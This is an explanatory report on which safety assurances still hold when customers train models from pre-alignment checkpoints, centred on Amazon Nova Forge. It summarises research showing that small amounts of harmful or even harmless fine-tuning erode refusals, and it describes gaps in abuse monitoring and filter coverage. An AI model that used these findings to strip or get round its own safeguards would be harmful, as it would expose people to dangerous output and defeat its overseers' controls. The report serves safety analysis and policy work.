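# Which safety assurances survive when customers build on pre-alignment checkpoints

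## How models are trained in stages, and what a safety assurance says

A pre-alignment checkpoint is a copy of a language model saved before its developer trained it to refuse harmful requests and follow the company's rules. Some AI companies let customers take such a copy and continue training it on their own data; Amazon Nova Forge is the leading example. The company that trained the original model is the original developer, and a company that trains it further is a downstream modifier. Customers and regulators judge a model's safety largely by the test results, descriptions of safeguards, commitments and contract terms that its original developer provides. Each of these is an assurance, a statement by a provider that others rely on as evidence of safety. ("Provider" has a narrower legal meaning in the EU AI Act.) Most assurances describe the finished model that the developer offers to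 everyone. A customer who started from an early checkpoint has a different model, and it is not obvious which assurances apply to it.

### From raw text to a released model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts in small steps. In pre-training, the model is trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. Reflection, a company that publishes its models' weights, used 23.8 trillion tokens to pre-train its model Beam, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A little over a third was English web text, another third was computer code, and most of the rest was science and mathematics. Pre-training gives the model most of its knowledge and its ability to use language. The resulting model, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives and follows instructions poorly.

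Mid-training has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for any phase between pre-training and post-training, typically on more specialised data mixed with general text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, coding, reasoning and handling long documents as the abilities mid-training adds. The phase is short compared with pre-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training stages are all public. The 32-billion-parameter model was pre-trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion in mid-training and another 100 billion with many long documents. The mid-training mix included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for the next stage.

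Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model produces its own answers and a scoring method rewards the better ones. Safety tuning is the part of post-training that deals with harmful requests. In its simplest form, the developer adds harmful requests paired with refusals to the fine-tuning examples, so the model learns to decline in the same way it learns to answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that when these pairs make up roughly 5% of the examples, that is often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

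Beam's safety tuning was more elaborate. Reflection trained two separate models, one by large-scale reinforcement learning on coding and other practical tasks, the other on safety and alignment. For the safety model, Reflection gave a language model the company's written safety policy and had it produce candidate answers with their reasoning. A second model removed answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones, and a third rewrote the reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy. Reflection then trained the safety model on the result without the policy in the prompt, so that the model had to learn the principles in its weights. Safety examples made up only 1.6% of that model's fine-tuning data. Reflection next used reinforcement learning on safety tasks, then combined the two models by distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the behaviour of both.

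How much of a released model's safety comes from this last stage seems to vary by model family. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) scored several families before and after the stage on two multilingual safety tests, where lower is safer. Llama-3.1's scores fell from 19.8 to 0.8 on the first test and from 48.2 to 4.4 on the second. Olmo 3's fell from 5.7 to 2.1 and from 45.9 to 7.0. But the base version of the Swiss model Apertus-v1.5 already scored 0.4 and 7.9, about the same as the finished version, and the base version of Qwen3.5 did well on the first test (1.5) and badly on the second (45.7). Low scores for base models need some caution, since a model that rambles gives little harmful help. On a further test, more than half of the Llama base model's replies ran to the length limit.

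Developers can also deliberately build safety into pre-training. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), this cut the success rate of attacks on a base model from 9.9% to 1.0%. So "pre-alignment" describes when the developer saved the checkpoint. Such checkpoints usually lack refusals, though some have more built-in caution than others.

### Why a customer might start early

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at some point in training. Developers save checkpoints mainly so that they can resume from the last one after a crash. During Beam's pre-training, Reflection saved a full copy of 7.7 terabytes every 250 steps. A few checkpoints are also used as starting points for other models. Ettinger and colleagues released all of their checkpoints.

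In *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge*, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, argues for starting from earlier checkpoints because ordinary fine-tuning comes "too late in the development lifecycle", when the model is already hard to steer towards a new field. On its current product page, AWS recommends the mid-trained checkpoint to customers with intermediate volumes of raw text and the pre-trained one to those with large volumes, because the pre-trained model is "at its peak for learning new domains".

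This is a seller's claim, and independent evidence only partly supports it. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) discusses loss of plasticity, a known effect in which a model becomes less able to adapt to new tasks. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports the effect in every model tested, though it weakened as models got larger. The models tested had only 5 million to 314 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models have.

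The more practical reason is that a company's archive consists of documents, while an assistant has learned from conversations. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026), a study of adapting models to Portuguese well-drilling reports, warns that continued pre-training (further training on large amounts of raw text) may damage an assistant's ability to follow instructions. A customer with billions of tokens of documents therefore has a good reason to train on them before the assistant stage and do the post-training afterwards, but this skips the original developer's safety tuning.

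### Measuring the amount of training

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. Several laws use it to decide who has which duties. The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing the token forward through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections on the way back takes about four. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies the formula to both pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any one token, only the active parameters count, as in the estimates for open models in *ÜberWeb* (2026).

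Beam is such a model, with 501.3 billion parameters in total and 23.4 billion active. Its pre-training took about 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would make the estimate more than twenty times too high. The estimate excludes reinforcement learning, which ran for four weeks on about 10,500 processors, compared with just under four weeks on 6,144 for pre-training. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) lets companies estimate compute from either the model's design or processor use, and accepts an error of up to 30%.

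When a customer continues training all of a model's parameters, the parameter count cancels out, so the customer's compute as a share of the original developer's is the ratio of their token counts. For a model like Beam, 238 billion added tokens would come to 1% of the pre-training compute. Such a percentage is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the post-training that turned the Olmo 3 family's base models into assistants used 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 5.93 trillion used for pre-training.

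### Descendants and siblings

Call the early checkpoint M0, the original developer's released model M, and the customer's model C. In ordinary fine-tuning all three lie on one line:

```
M0 → safety tuning → M (tested) → customer's training → C
```

When the customer starts from the early checkpoint, the line forks:

```
M0 → safety tuning → M (tested)
M0 → customer's training → C
```

In the first arrangement, the customer trains C from M. The test of M is therefore evidence about an earlier version of C, and one can ask how much the customer's training weakened the tested behaviour. In the second arrangement, C and M are trained separately from the same pre-alignment checkpoint, so the test of M is not a test of any earlier version of C. C never received the safety tuning, so the customer's training could not have weakened it.

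M and C were both built from M0, so C started with everything M inherited, including most of M's knowledge. This matters for some assurances, but a test of M measures the combined effect of inheritance and tuning. If M declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, the result alone does not show whether M0 lacked the knowledge or tuning taught M to withhold it.

Siblings of this kind are common. Ettinger and colleagues trained three sorts of model from the same Olmo 3 base: one that reasons at length before answering, one that answers directly, and a group of research models that went straight to reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. Siblings can also behave very differently, as Neuwinger and colleagues found when they trained the original Apertus base model on their own mix of safety and general instruction data. The vendor's finished Apertus scored 82.6 on a test of refusing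 harmless requests, where lower is better. Its new sibling scored 15.0, but did worse than the vendor's model on both safety tests. The vendor's figures would therefore have overstated both the sibling's tendency to refuse harmless requests and its safety. These differences arose even though both parties included safety data, which a customer who trains only on engineering manuals would not include.

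Reflection built both its coding model and its safety model on Beam's pre-training, but it did not assume that the safety of one would carry over to the other. It used further training to transfer the safety behaviour to the coding model, and this changed the behaviour. Compared with the safety model, the coding model refused harmful requests 4.4% less often in relative terms, and answered harmless ones helpfully 9.9% more often.

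Some techniques produce a C that contains something of M. The well-drilling study describes two. One trains a small set of additional weights on the base model and then attaches them to the finished assistant. The other takes a model after continued pre-training and adds the numerical difference between the base model and the assistant. The stated aim is to keep the ability to follow instructions, and only testing can show whether the refusals carry over too.

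### Six kinds of assurance

The best-known place for assurances is the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and safeguards. These assurances fall into six kinds, and a single card often mixes different ones. A change to the model affects some kinds more than others. Most of the examples below come from the *Beam Model Technical Report*, but those for runtime controls and contract terms are generic.

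| What the assurance is about | Example | What C would need |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Beam answered 61% of questions on laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens; 31% already beats the median expert | Knowledge and skill at about the same level |
| Behaviour | Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests in conversation | The learned refusals, in its weights |
| Runtime controls | A filter outside the model blocks questions about nerve agents | The filter, running on its traffic |
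| Training data | Reflection filtered sexual content and sensitive personal information out of the pre-training text | A training history that the filtering covers |
| The company's process | Outside firms attacked Beam before its release | The same procedure, applied to C |
| Contract terms | The provider's terms forbid weapons development | A clause that extends to C |

Capabilities and behaviour are the easiest to confuse, since both are tested by putting questions to a model. A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do, while a safeguards evaluation tests whether its refusals and filters hold. Refusals can make a model seem less capable than it is. On one test of advanced biology, Beam got 37.9% right, and 39.8% when Reflection excluded the questions it had refused. The gap is small because Beam refused only 4.9% of the questions. A model that refused most of them would score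 low even if it could answer them correctly.

For that reason, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should test each model both with and without its safeguards. If the model shows no dangerous abilities without safeguards, it is probably safe even if someone removes them. If it does show such abilities but refuses reliably with safeguards in place, it may be fit for use through a controlled service. The developer should have highly reliable safeguards before letting outsiders fine-tune it. Access to an early checkpoint goes a step further, because the outsider receives a model that has not yet been trained to refuse.

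Tests without safeguards would thus be more useful for C, but Bowen and colleagues found in their review that companies rarely reported tests both with and without safeguards. OpenAI reported both for o1. Google's published tests of dangerous capabilities in Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, and the document for DeepSeek-V3 included no safety evaluation. Even a good test without safeguards may not be a test of M0. Developers often train helpfulness and refusal together, so no finished model without refusals exists, and they have to build a "helpful-only" version specially for the evaluation. If they build it from M0, that version is another sibling of C, and a more informative one than M because it shows what a model with the shared knowledge can do without refusals.

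An assurance of any of the six kinds survives if what it describes is still present in C, or if there is evidence that it carries over. Presence is sometimes a plain fact. The text that Reflection filtered would still have shaped the weights of any model that started from Beam's pre-trained checkpoint, so the statement about filtering would remain true of that text, though it would not cover documents a customer added. A filter outside the weights works on C if somebody runs it there. Refusals are harder to confirm because nobody can find them by looking at the weights, so the evidence has to come from tests of C or from experiments on how similar training affects similar models.

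When an assurance lapses, we have less evidence that C is safe, but C may still be safe. Neuwinger and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 base model on their safety data alone. The resulting sibling model matched the vendor's direct-answer model on one safety test and beat it on the other, 1.5 to 7.0, but was much worse at following instructions. They could report both results because they tested the new model themselves.

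## Amazon Nova Forge: early checkpoints sold as a service

AWS launched Nova Forge, a subscription service for training private versions of Amazon's Nova models, at its re:Invent conference on 2 December 2025. It cost $100,000 a year at launch, according to BusinessGhana's *AWS doubles down on custom LLMs*. Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025) lists Booking.com, Reddit, Sony, Nomura Research Institute, Nimbus Therapeutics, Cosine AI and OpenBabylon as early customers.

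A customer chooses a pre-trained, mid-trained or post-trained checkpoint of a Nova model, then uploads its own data, which it can blend with datasets that Amazon has curated. Training runs on SageMaker AI, AWS's service for building and running models. The customer can add reinforcement learning in which its own software scores the model's answers. AWS's examples are chemistry tools that rate molecular designs and robot simulations that penalise collisions. The finished model runs on SageMaker AI or on Bedrock, AWS's service for using models over the internet. eWeek's *Here's Everything AWS Announced at re:Invent 2025* points out that customers never receive the weights, so they cannot take the model off Amazon.

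Amazon calls the resulting models "Novellas". In its announcement, Amazon compares Forge with three alternatives. It says that customising a finished proprietary model allows only superficial changes, and that building one from scratch is enormously expensive. A company can also continue training an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, but without the original training data, the model may lose general abilities. Amazon's curated data is meant to solve that problem.

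Forge customers can start supervised fine-tuning from Nova's own base checkpoint, from a base checkpoint they have already trained further, or from the instruction-tuned Nova. A model built on the instruction-tuned Nova starts with Amazon's safety tuning, so the question is how much of that tuning survives. Most of the customers quoted in *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs*, AWS's current product page, seem to start from the instruction-tuned Nova. Nimbus used supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning with Nova 2 Lite to predict the properties of molecules. Sony and Cosine AI used reinforcement fine-tuning, and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries customised Nova 2 Lite in two stages. None of them mentions starting from a pre-trained or mid-trained checkpoint. Amazon certainly sells early checkpoints, but the quotes don't show how many customers build on them.

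In its first year, Nova Forge has expanded from one AWS region to several. In July 2026, Amazon began winding down most of the Nova line, including the Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas models, and moved resources to a single new frontier model. Existing customers keep their support (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*). On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for software engineering and other work by AI agents (Amazon, 2026). Alongside Nova Forge, AWS now offers tools for fine-tuning Ergo and other companies' open-weight models, such as Gemma, Nemotron and Qwen. The early Nova checkpoints are still on sale.

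### Data mixing and "safety benefits"

A model that trains only on new material can lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Mixing in data similar to what it trained on earlier counters this, because the model has to keep performing well on that data. In the launch post, AWS claims that blending in Amazon's data significantly reduces forgetting compared with training on the customer's data alone. AWS also says that mixing helps preserve "safety benefits", general intelligence and the ability to follow instructions.

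AWS gives no measurements to support this claim, such as how often any Forge model refused harmful requests with or without the curated data. The claim is plausible for a customer who starts from the post-trained checkpoint, because that model already refuses some requests and the mixture may slow the loss of that behavior. A pre-trained checkpoint has little or no refusal behavior to preserve, only whatever caution it learned from the pre-training text.

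Mixing could still teach a model to refuse harmful requests if Amazon's datasets contain examples of refusals. A few per cent of the fine-tuning examples can be enough to make a model much safer. But AWS describes its labelled datasets as a way to maintain broad abilities such as instruction following, and does not mention refusals. Mixing is also optional. A fair test would be to train each of the three checkpoints on the same customer data, with and without Amazon's mixture, and compare how the six resulting models respond to harmful requests. Amazon could run this test better than any customer, because it can repeat it across many kinds of data.

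### The optional toolkit and the adjustable filters

Amazon also offers Forge customers a Responsible AI Toolkit. AWS's user guide, *Amazon Nova Forge*, says customers can use the toolkit to align a model with Nova's guidelines during training and to add runtime controls that moderate its answers. AWS's *Responsible use*, written for the first generation of Nova, says those guidelines direct Amazon to moderate content that promotes or facilitates violence, the drug trade, child abuse, cybercrime and several other harms.

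AWS offers customers the toolkit but does not make it a condition of using Forge. The steps in AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup* are administrative. The customer confirms it has administrator rights, requests access, waits for the Nova team's approval, tags an account role and sets up a computing cluster. None involves the toolkit or a safety test of the trained model. Amazon's approval comes before training starts, so it can only be a check on the customer.

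A customer who does use the toolkit may end up with a model that refuses reliably. Neuwinger and colleagues showed that an outside team can train fairly safe models from other companies' base models. But the refusals would come from the customer's own training, and only testing the customer's model could show how well they work.

Some customers want weaker controls. A company that moderates an online forum, for example, needs a model that can read and discuss abusive posts. AWS's *Amazon Nova Lite and Pro Customizable Content Moderation Settings* describes how customers with approved business uses can loosen the controls in four areas:

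- safety, which covers dangerous activities, weapons and controlled substances
- sensitive content, such as profanity, nudity and bullying
- fairness, meaning bias and cultural considerations
- security, which covers malware and malicious content

Customers can loosen the controls on security alone, on the other three areas together, or on all four. A customer who only needs the model to use profanity must therefore also accept looser controls on weapons and drugs. Protections for privacy and against harm to children always stay on.

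AWS limits these settings to Nova Lite and Pro. The setup guide specifies version 1.0 of both, although the Forge user guide has instructions for installing software for Nova Lite 2.0. The settings work with only one method of hosting custom models on Bedrock, and in only one region. AWS does not mention pre-trained or mid-trained checkpoints in either document.

Nova's two main layers of control are the alignment of the model itself and a separate "output model" that checks its answers at runtime. AWS does not specify which layer provides the fixed protections for children and privacy. Protections in the output model can work on any Forge model behind it, but a model built from an early checkpoint starts without any that depend on alignment.

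### Monitoring without human review

AWS also monitors Forge models for abuse, regardless of how the customer trained them. *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automated classifiers that label harmful content in users' inputs and the model's outputs. AWS uses the results to look for repeated policy violations. It may then ask the customer for an explanation, and may suspend a customer who does not answer or comply. It can also block images that appear to show child sexual abuse and report them to the authorities.

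No person at AWS reads the inputs or outputs, and SageMaker Inference does not store them. Companies that handle confidential material will want this, but it limits what AWS can investigate. AWS has no transcript to review if a classifier misses a dangerous conversation, and the customer has to provide the context if it flags a harmless one.

AWS also does not commit to running its classifiers on Forge models. It states that it "may run these classifiers", and its Service Terms use "may" in the same way. Customers therefore know that AWS has a monitoring system and reserves the right to use it, but not how much of their traffic it covers or how often it catches harmful requests. Much of the system is also designed to find patterns of misuse over time, whereas a refusal trained into the model's weights stops a single harmful answer before anyone sees it.

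### What the contract covers

AWS lists Forge models among its "Indemnified Generative AI Services" in the Service Terms of 11 May 2026. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents, still showed them on the list on 20 August. The indemnity, set out in section 50.10, covers only intellectual property claims. If someone claims that a model's output infringes their rights, AWS will defend the customer and pay any final judgment or settlement, with no cap on the amount.

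AWS excludes several kinds of claim, including trademark claims and claims over output that the customer should have known might infringe. Three exclusions matter particularly for Forge:

- The customer's own data infringes someone's rights.
- The customer modified the model, and the infringement would not have happened otherwise.
- The customer interfered with the available filters or failed to enable them.

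Every Forge model is a modified model, so the second exclusion could decide many disputes. Suppose a Forge model reproduces several pages of a textbook. The indemnity should apply if Amazon trained Nova on the book and Nova would have reproduced the pages anyway, but not if the pages came from the customer's archive. The case is harder if the early checkpoint would have reproduced the pages but the released Nova would not have. The customer's training did not cause the copying, but the customer chose a starting point without the tuning that prevents it. AWS does not explain which version of Nova should be used for the comparison.

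The exclusion for filters gives customers a financial reason to use controls that are otherwise optional, since a company that leaves them off may lose its indemnity. It is less clear whether loosening the controls with Amazon's approval would count as interference.

The indemnity does not cover harm caused by dangerous output. If a Forge model helped someone make a poison, section 50.10 would not protect the customer against a claim by the victim. Elsewhere in the terms, AWS makes customers responsible for using its AI services lawfully. It also warns that these services, including Forge, are not intended for hazardous environments or critical systems where failures could cause serious injury. Liability for such uses stays with the customer.

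Section 60.3 gives the customer exclusive use of its Forge model. AWS promises not to access or use the model except as necessary to provide the service or obey the law. Customers who train on trade secrets need such a promise, but it makes it harder for Amazon to vouch for the model. The terms include automated abuse detection in the service, but a full safety evaluation by Amazon would be harder to justify without the customer's agreement.

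Another clause forbids customers from extracting the weights of AWS's models. This indirectly helps safety by keeping Forge models on servers where AWS can monitor them and suspend access.

### Testing Amazon's safety framework against a customer's model

Amazon's main promises about dangerous capabilities are in its Frontier Model Safety Framework, which it published for the 2025 AI summit in Paris. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, were still citing the 2025 version the following January. Amazon defines a critical threshold in each of three areas:

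- Weapons: the model could enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Cyberattacks: the model could help a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them.
- AI research: the model could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risks.

Amazon promises in its framework to test its frontier models before deployment, and not to deploy a model that reaches a threshold until it has suitable safeguards. The promise covers models "developed by Amazon", and Amazon does not discuss customers' models in the framework. AWS markets Forge as a way for customers to build their own models, telling them that "Every model you build stays yours". On that description the customer is the developer, even though Amazon trained the checkpoint, wrote the training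 recipes and runs the computers. The EU AI Act has its own test for when a customer becomes a provider, covered in a later section.

The table applies the framework's main elements to a Forge model that starts from a pre-trained checkpoint.

| Element of the framework | What reaches the customer's model |
|---|---|
| Removing unsafe material from training data | Its effect on the checkpoint; the customer's data is separate |
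| Testing the most a model can do | Indirect evidence, from a test of the released Nova |
| Testing whether safeguards hold | Nothing about refusals; possibly something about shared filters |
| Re-evaluation before major updates | No clear promise when the customer does the updating |
| Alignment training | Nothing, unless the customer carries it out |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | Whatever controls run where the model is hosted |
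| Resistance to malicious fine-tuning | Nothing, since it protects earlier alignment training |
| Security of the weights | AWS's protections, while the model stays on AWS |

Resistance to fine-tuning is the assurance that most clearly does not apply to early checkpoints. Amazon says it trains its models so that malicious customers cannot easily undo "initial Responsible AI alignment training by the Amazon team". That claim is relevant to the post-trained checkpoint, where it can be compared with experiments on how easily further training removes refusals. But a pre-trained checkpoint has not yet had that alignment training, so a malicious customer would have nothing to undo.

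Amazon's promise to re-evaluate its models is harder to apply to Forge. Amazon says it will test deployed models again before any major update that could "meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". Forge exists to enhance capabilities in the customer's field, but the customer decides on the training, and Amazon's framework contains no promise to test the result. Nimbus reports that its customised Nova beat general models such as Claude Sonnet 4 by 20–50% at predicting molecular properties. This ability is useful for finding medicines, and the result is not evidence about weapons. It does suggest that a customer's training can take a model well beyond the general-purpose Nova that Amazon tested, in a field where Amazon is watching for danger.

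It is also uncertain whether selling access to an early checkpoint counts as deployment. Amazon's framework uses several phrases, including "publicly deployed" and "publicly released", and a subscription that requires approval is arguably not public. This matters because, in the user guide, Amazon promises Forge customers access to new Nova models "before they are widely available". Amazon has undertaken to publish safety information in connection with a model's launch, for example in its service card, Amazon's version of a system card. A Forge customer could therefore begin training before the card exists. Once published, the card describes the released model. The Nova 2 Lite card, for example, lists supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary way to customise a finished model, among the customisation options.

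### Why results without safeguards carry over better

A model that a customer builds from an early Nova checkpoint probably shares any gaps in Nova's knowledge but lacks its refusals, and it has Nova's filters only if someone runs them on it. Tests of Nova without its refusals and filters are therefore a better guide to the customer's model than tests with them in place.

This is another reason for companies to report results both with and without safeguards, as Bowen and colleagues propose. Their argument is mostly about attackers, who may get around refusals with clever prompts, remove them by fine-tuning, or steal the weights. A test without safeguards estimates what such an attacker could achieve. Someone who starts from a pre-alignment checkpoint is in a similar position without having to attack anything.

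Bowen and colleagues define the version to test as one that refuses no requests and is at least as capable as the released model on requests the released model does not refuse. They found that companies used looser definitions. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" models without saying how often they still refused. Meta described some tests of Llama 3.1 as "without guardrails", but those models still refused requests. Outside evaluators mostly tested the versions with safeguards. Bowen and colleagues want standard methods, minimum requirements for public reporting and mandatory disclosure of both sets of results to approved government bodies. If details are too dangerous to publish, a company could publicly state only whether the model crossed a threshold.

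Their argument is also a partial defence of Forge, because weak refusals matter less in a model without dangerous capabilities. Nova 2 Lite is no longer near the frontier, and a model built from its early checkpoint might have no such capabilities. This defence works only if Amazon has good evidence about what the model can do without safeguards. Even then, the weak refusals would be a warning for later, more capable models.

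Krishna and colleagues provide some evidence of that kind, but they do not report separate results with and without safeguards, so readers have to infer which results depend on the safeguards. In the automated tests, Nova 2 Lite correctly answered about 82% of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and 71% of those on chemistry, which it could hardly have done if it had often refused. It found the right correction for 49% of flawed laboratory procedures, compared with 34% for the older Nova 1.0 Pro. On a hard test of practical virology, it scored 29%, above the 22.1% average of expert virologists.

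These scores are probably a reasonable first estimate for a sibling model. They may be too high, because Nova 2 Lite can reason at length before answering, and some of that ability probably came from later training that the sibling lacks. But a customer could raise the sibling's scores by adding a large archive of chemistry papers to its training data.

The largest study in the evaluation is harder to apply to models built on early checkpoints. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, ran an exercise with nearly 800 people to test whether Nova 2 Lite would help them plan attacks. The firm concluded that the model was below the weapons threshold overall. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, Krishna and colleagues took the result as confirmation that Amazon's "existing safety systems" work. This suggests that the participants used a model with its safeguards on. If so, the study cannot show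 what they would have achieved without those safeguards.

The study found that Nova 2 Lite meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for related topics. Those safeguards are outside the model, so the knowledge is presumably still in its weights. If Nova acquired that knowledge in pre-training, a Forge customer's model starts with it too. In describing its abuse detection, AWS says only that general classifiers may run, so it is unclear whether the new filters also cover Forge models.

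The cybersecurity tests make it difficult to tell whether Nova was unable to carry out attacks or held back. Nova 2 Lite did 7.5% better than Nova 1.0 Pro on 40 hacking challenges, with most of the gain on easy ones. In one challenge, it identified a flaw in a program but did not produce a working attack. In another, Krishna and colleagues report, it met security barriers and kept to "legitimate assessment" instead of "aggressive exploitation". If Nova lacked the ability, a model built from an earlier checkpoint would probably fail too, but if Nova had learned to hold back, that model might succeed. Rerunning the same challenges on a version that does not refuse would help settle the question.

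The evidence on AI research applies more readily to models that customers build. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Amazon's results and concluded that Nova 2 Lite did not cross the threshold. METR relied mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied, and on information that helped it rule out a serious underestimate of the model's abilities. This conclusion concerns what the model can do, and it would be surprising if a customer's additional training turned such a model into a fully automated AI researcher.

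Krishna and colleagues write that external reviewers agree that the model is safe to release "under the current mitigation stack", meaning its refusals, filters and monitoring. This is broader than METR's published statement, which does not cover refusals or filters. That conclusion also depends on protections that a model built from an early checkpoint has only in part.

Amazon sometimes applies its results to other versions of a model. Nova Act, its service for agents that operate websites, runs on a custom version of Nova 2 Lite, and Krishna and colleagues call their evaluation "indicative" of that version as well. This is a reasonable inference if Amazon started from the finished model and knows what it changed. For Forge, Amazon could do better by building a "helpful-only" version of each early checkpoint and publishing the test results. Every customer who started from that checkpoint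 could then use the results as a baseline and test only for what its own data had added.

### Mistral Forge and models outside the seller's reach

Mistral AI, a French developer, introduced a service called Forge in March 2026. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Forge*, customers can use their own data in pre-training, post-training and reinforcement learning. Early partners include the chip-equipment maker ASML, Ericsson, the European Space Agency and two Singaporean government bodies, DSO National Laboratories and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency. Mistral does not say whether customers start from scratch or from one of its checkpoints, so it is hard to tell what safety training, if any, their models inherit.

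The main difference from Amazon's service is that Mistral's customers can run the finished model on their own infrastructure. Mistral presents this as strategic autonomy, which makes sense for a defence laboratory that cannot send its questions to another company's servers. Mistral's software tracks a model's scores during training to keep it from getting worse on benchmarks the customer cares about. Customers can also test a model against their own compliance rules before using it. But Mistral does not say that it monitors models in use, and it would have no obvious way to monitor one on a closed network. A customer there would have to build its own filters, investigate its own incidents and decide when to switch the model off.

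Amazon now sells a similar product, Ergo, whose weights customers can download from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, customise and run on their own hardware (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). A customised Ergo starts from a finished model, so Amazon's tests of Ergo would at least describe an earlier version of it. A model built from an early Nova checkpoint doesn't start from a finished model, but AWS can still run its abuse detection on it and cut off access. A customer who downloads Ergo can avoid both controls.

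## Safety behaviour after further training: what experiments found

Most experiments on further training start from a finished model, as customised versions of Ergo do, and measure how much of its safety tuning survives. An early Nova checkpoint refuses few requests, so anyone building on it needs to know how much safety later training can add, but there is much less research on that question.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

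The best-known early experiment is from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary instruction datasets for one pass, then gave each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the "harmfulness rate" is the share that received the worst grade. Training on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, raised this rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly, a similar dataset, raised it slightly less.

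Deliberately harmful data weakened safety far more than harmless data did. Training on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 88.8%. But the effect of harmless data matters more to most companies, because well-intentioned customers have no reason to expect it.

When the training data was harmless, safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than those for other categories in every case, so an average score can hide a large loss in one area. Larger learning rates, which make each adjustment to the weights bigger, generally led to more harmful answers, as did smaller batches of examples.

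*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a similar study with the newer Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. The study used 14,624 examples from each of the same two datasets, in versions without safety-related questions, so that the data would not teach the models to refuse. Safety fell, and the test results became less consistent. A company that tests its fine-tuned model only once could therefore get a misleading score.

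One explanation for the loss of safety behaviour after further training is that safety tuning is shallow. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) notes that it uses a comparatively small dataset and often changes the weights only modestly. *SafeAnchor* (2026) cites earlier findings that its effect is concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer. A model that starts with a refusal will usually continue refusing, but training on thousands of cooperative answers could change how it starts. Qi and colleagues suggest two other causes. The model may forget its earlier training, or being helpful may conflict with being harmless. *SafeAnchor* adds that the safety losses accumulate when a company adapts one model to several fields in turn.

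The original developer can also weaken a model's safety behaviour through further training. In September 2026 Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, described work on its Olmo 3 models by Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, had improved Olmo's general abilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as those presented as fiction. Goodfire used Olmo's public training data to trace part of the change to pairs in which the answer marked as better helped with a harmful request.

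### Specialist models

Most of the recent evidence on specialist models comes from medicine. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compares the II-Medical models with the Qwen3 models they were fine-tuned from. After fine-tuning, the safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the model with 8 billion parameters and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the one with 32 billion. The larger medical model was still the safer of the two, but its score had fallen more. By the third turn of the test's three-turn conversations, both II-Medical models scored below 4.0.

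*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared other medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found mixed results. UltraMedical was consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. For MedGemma, the effect depended on model size. Across all the pairs, medical fine-tuning did not significantly improve safety.

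*MedRiskEval* (2025) reports that the MediPhi medical models refused nearly 100% of the unsafe requests in XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe prompts, and responded to both safe and unsafe prompts much as the model they started from did. So further training often erodes safety behaviour, but a careful developer can avoid this, at least on general tests like XSTest.

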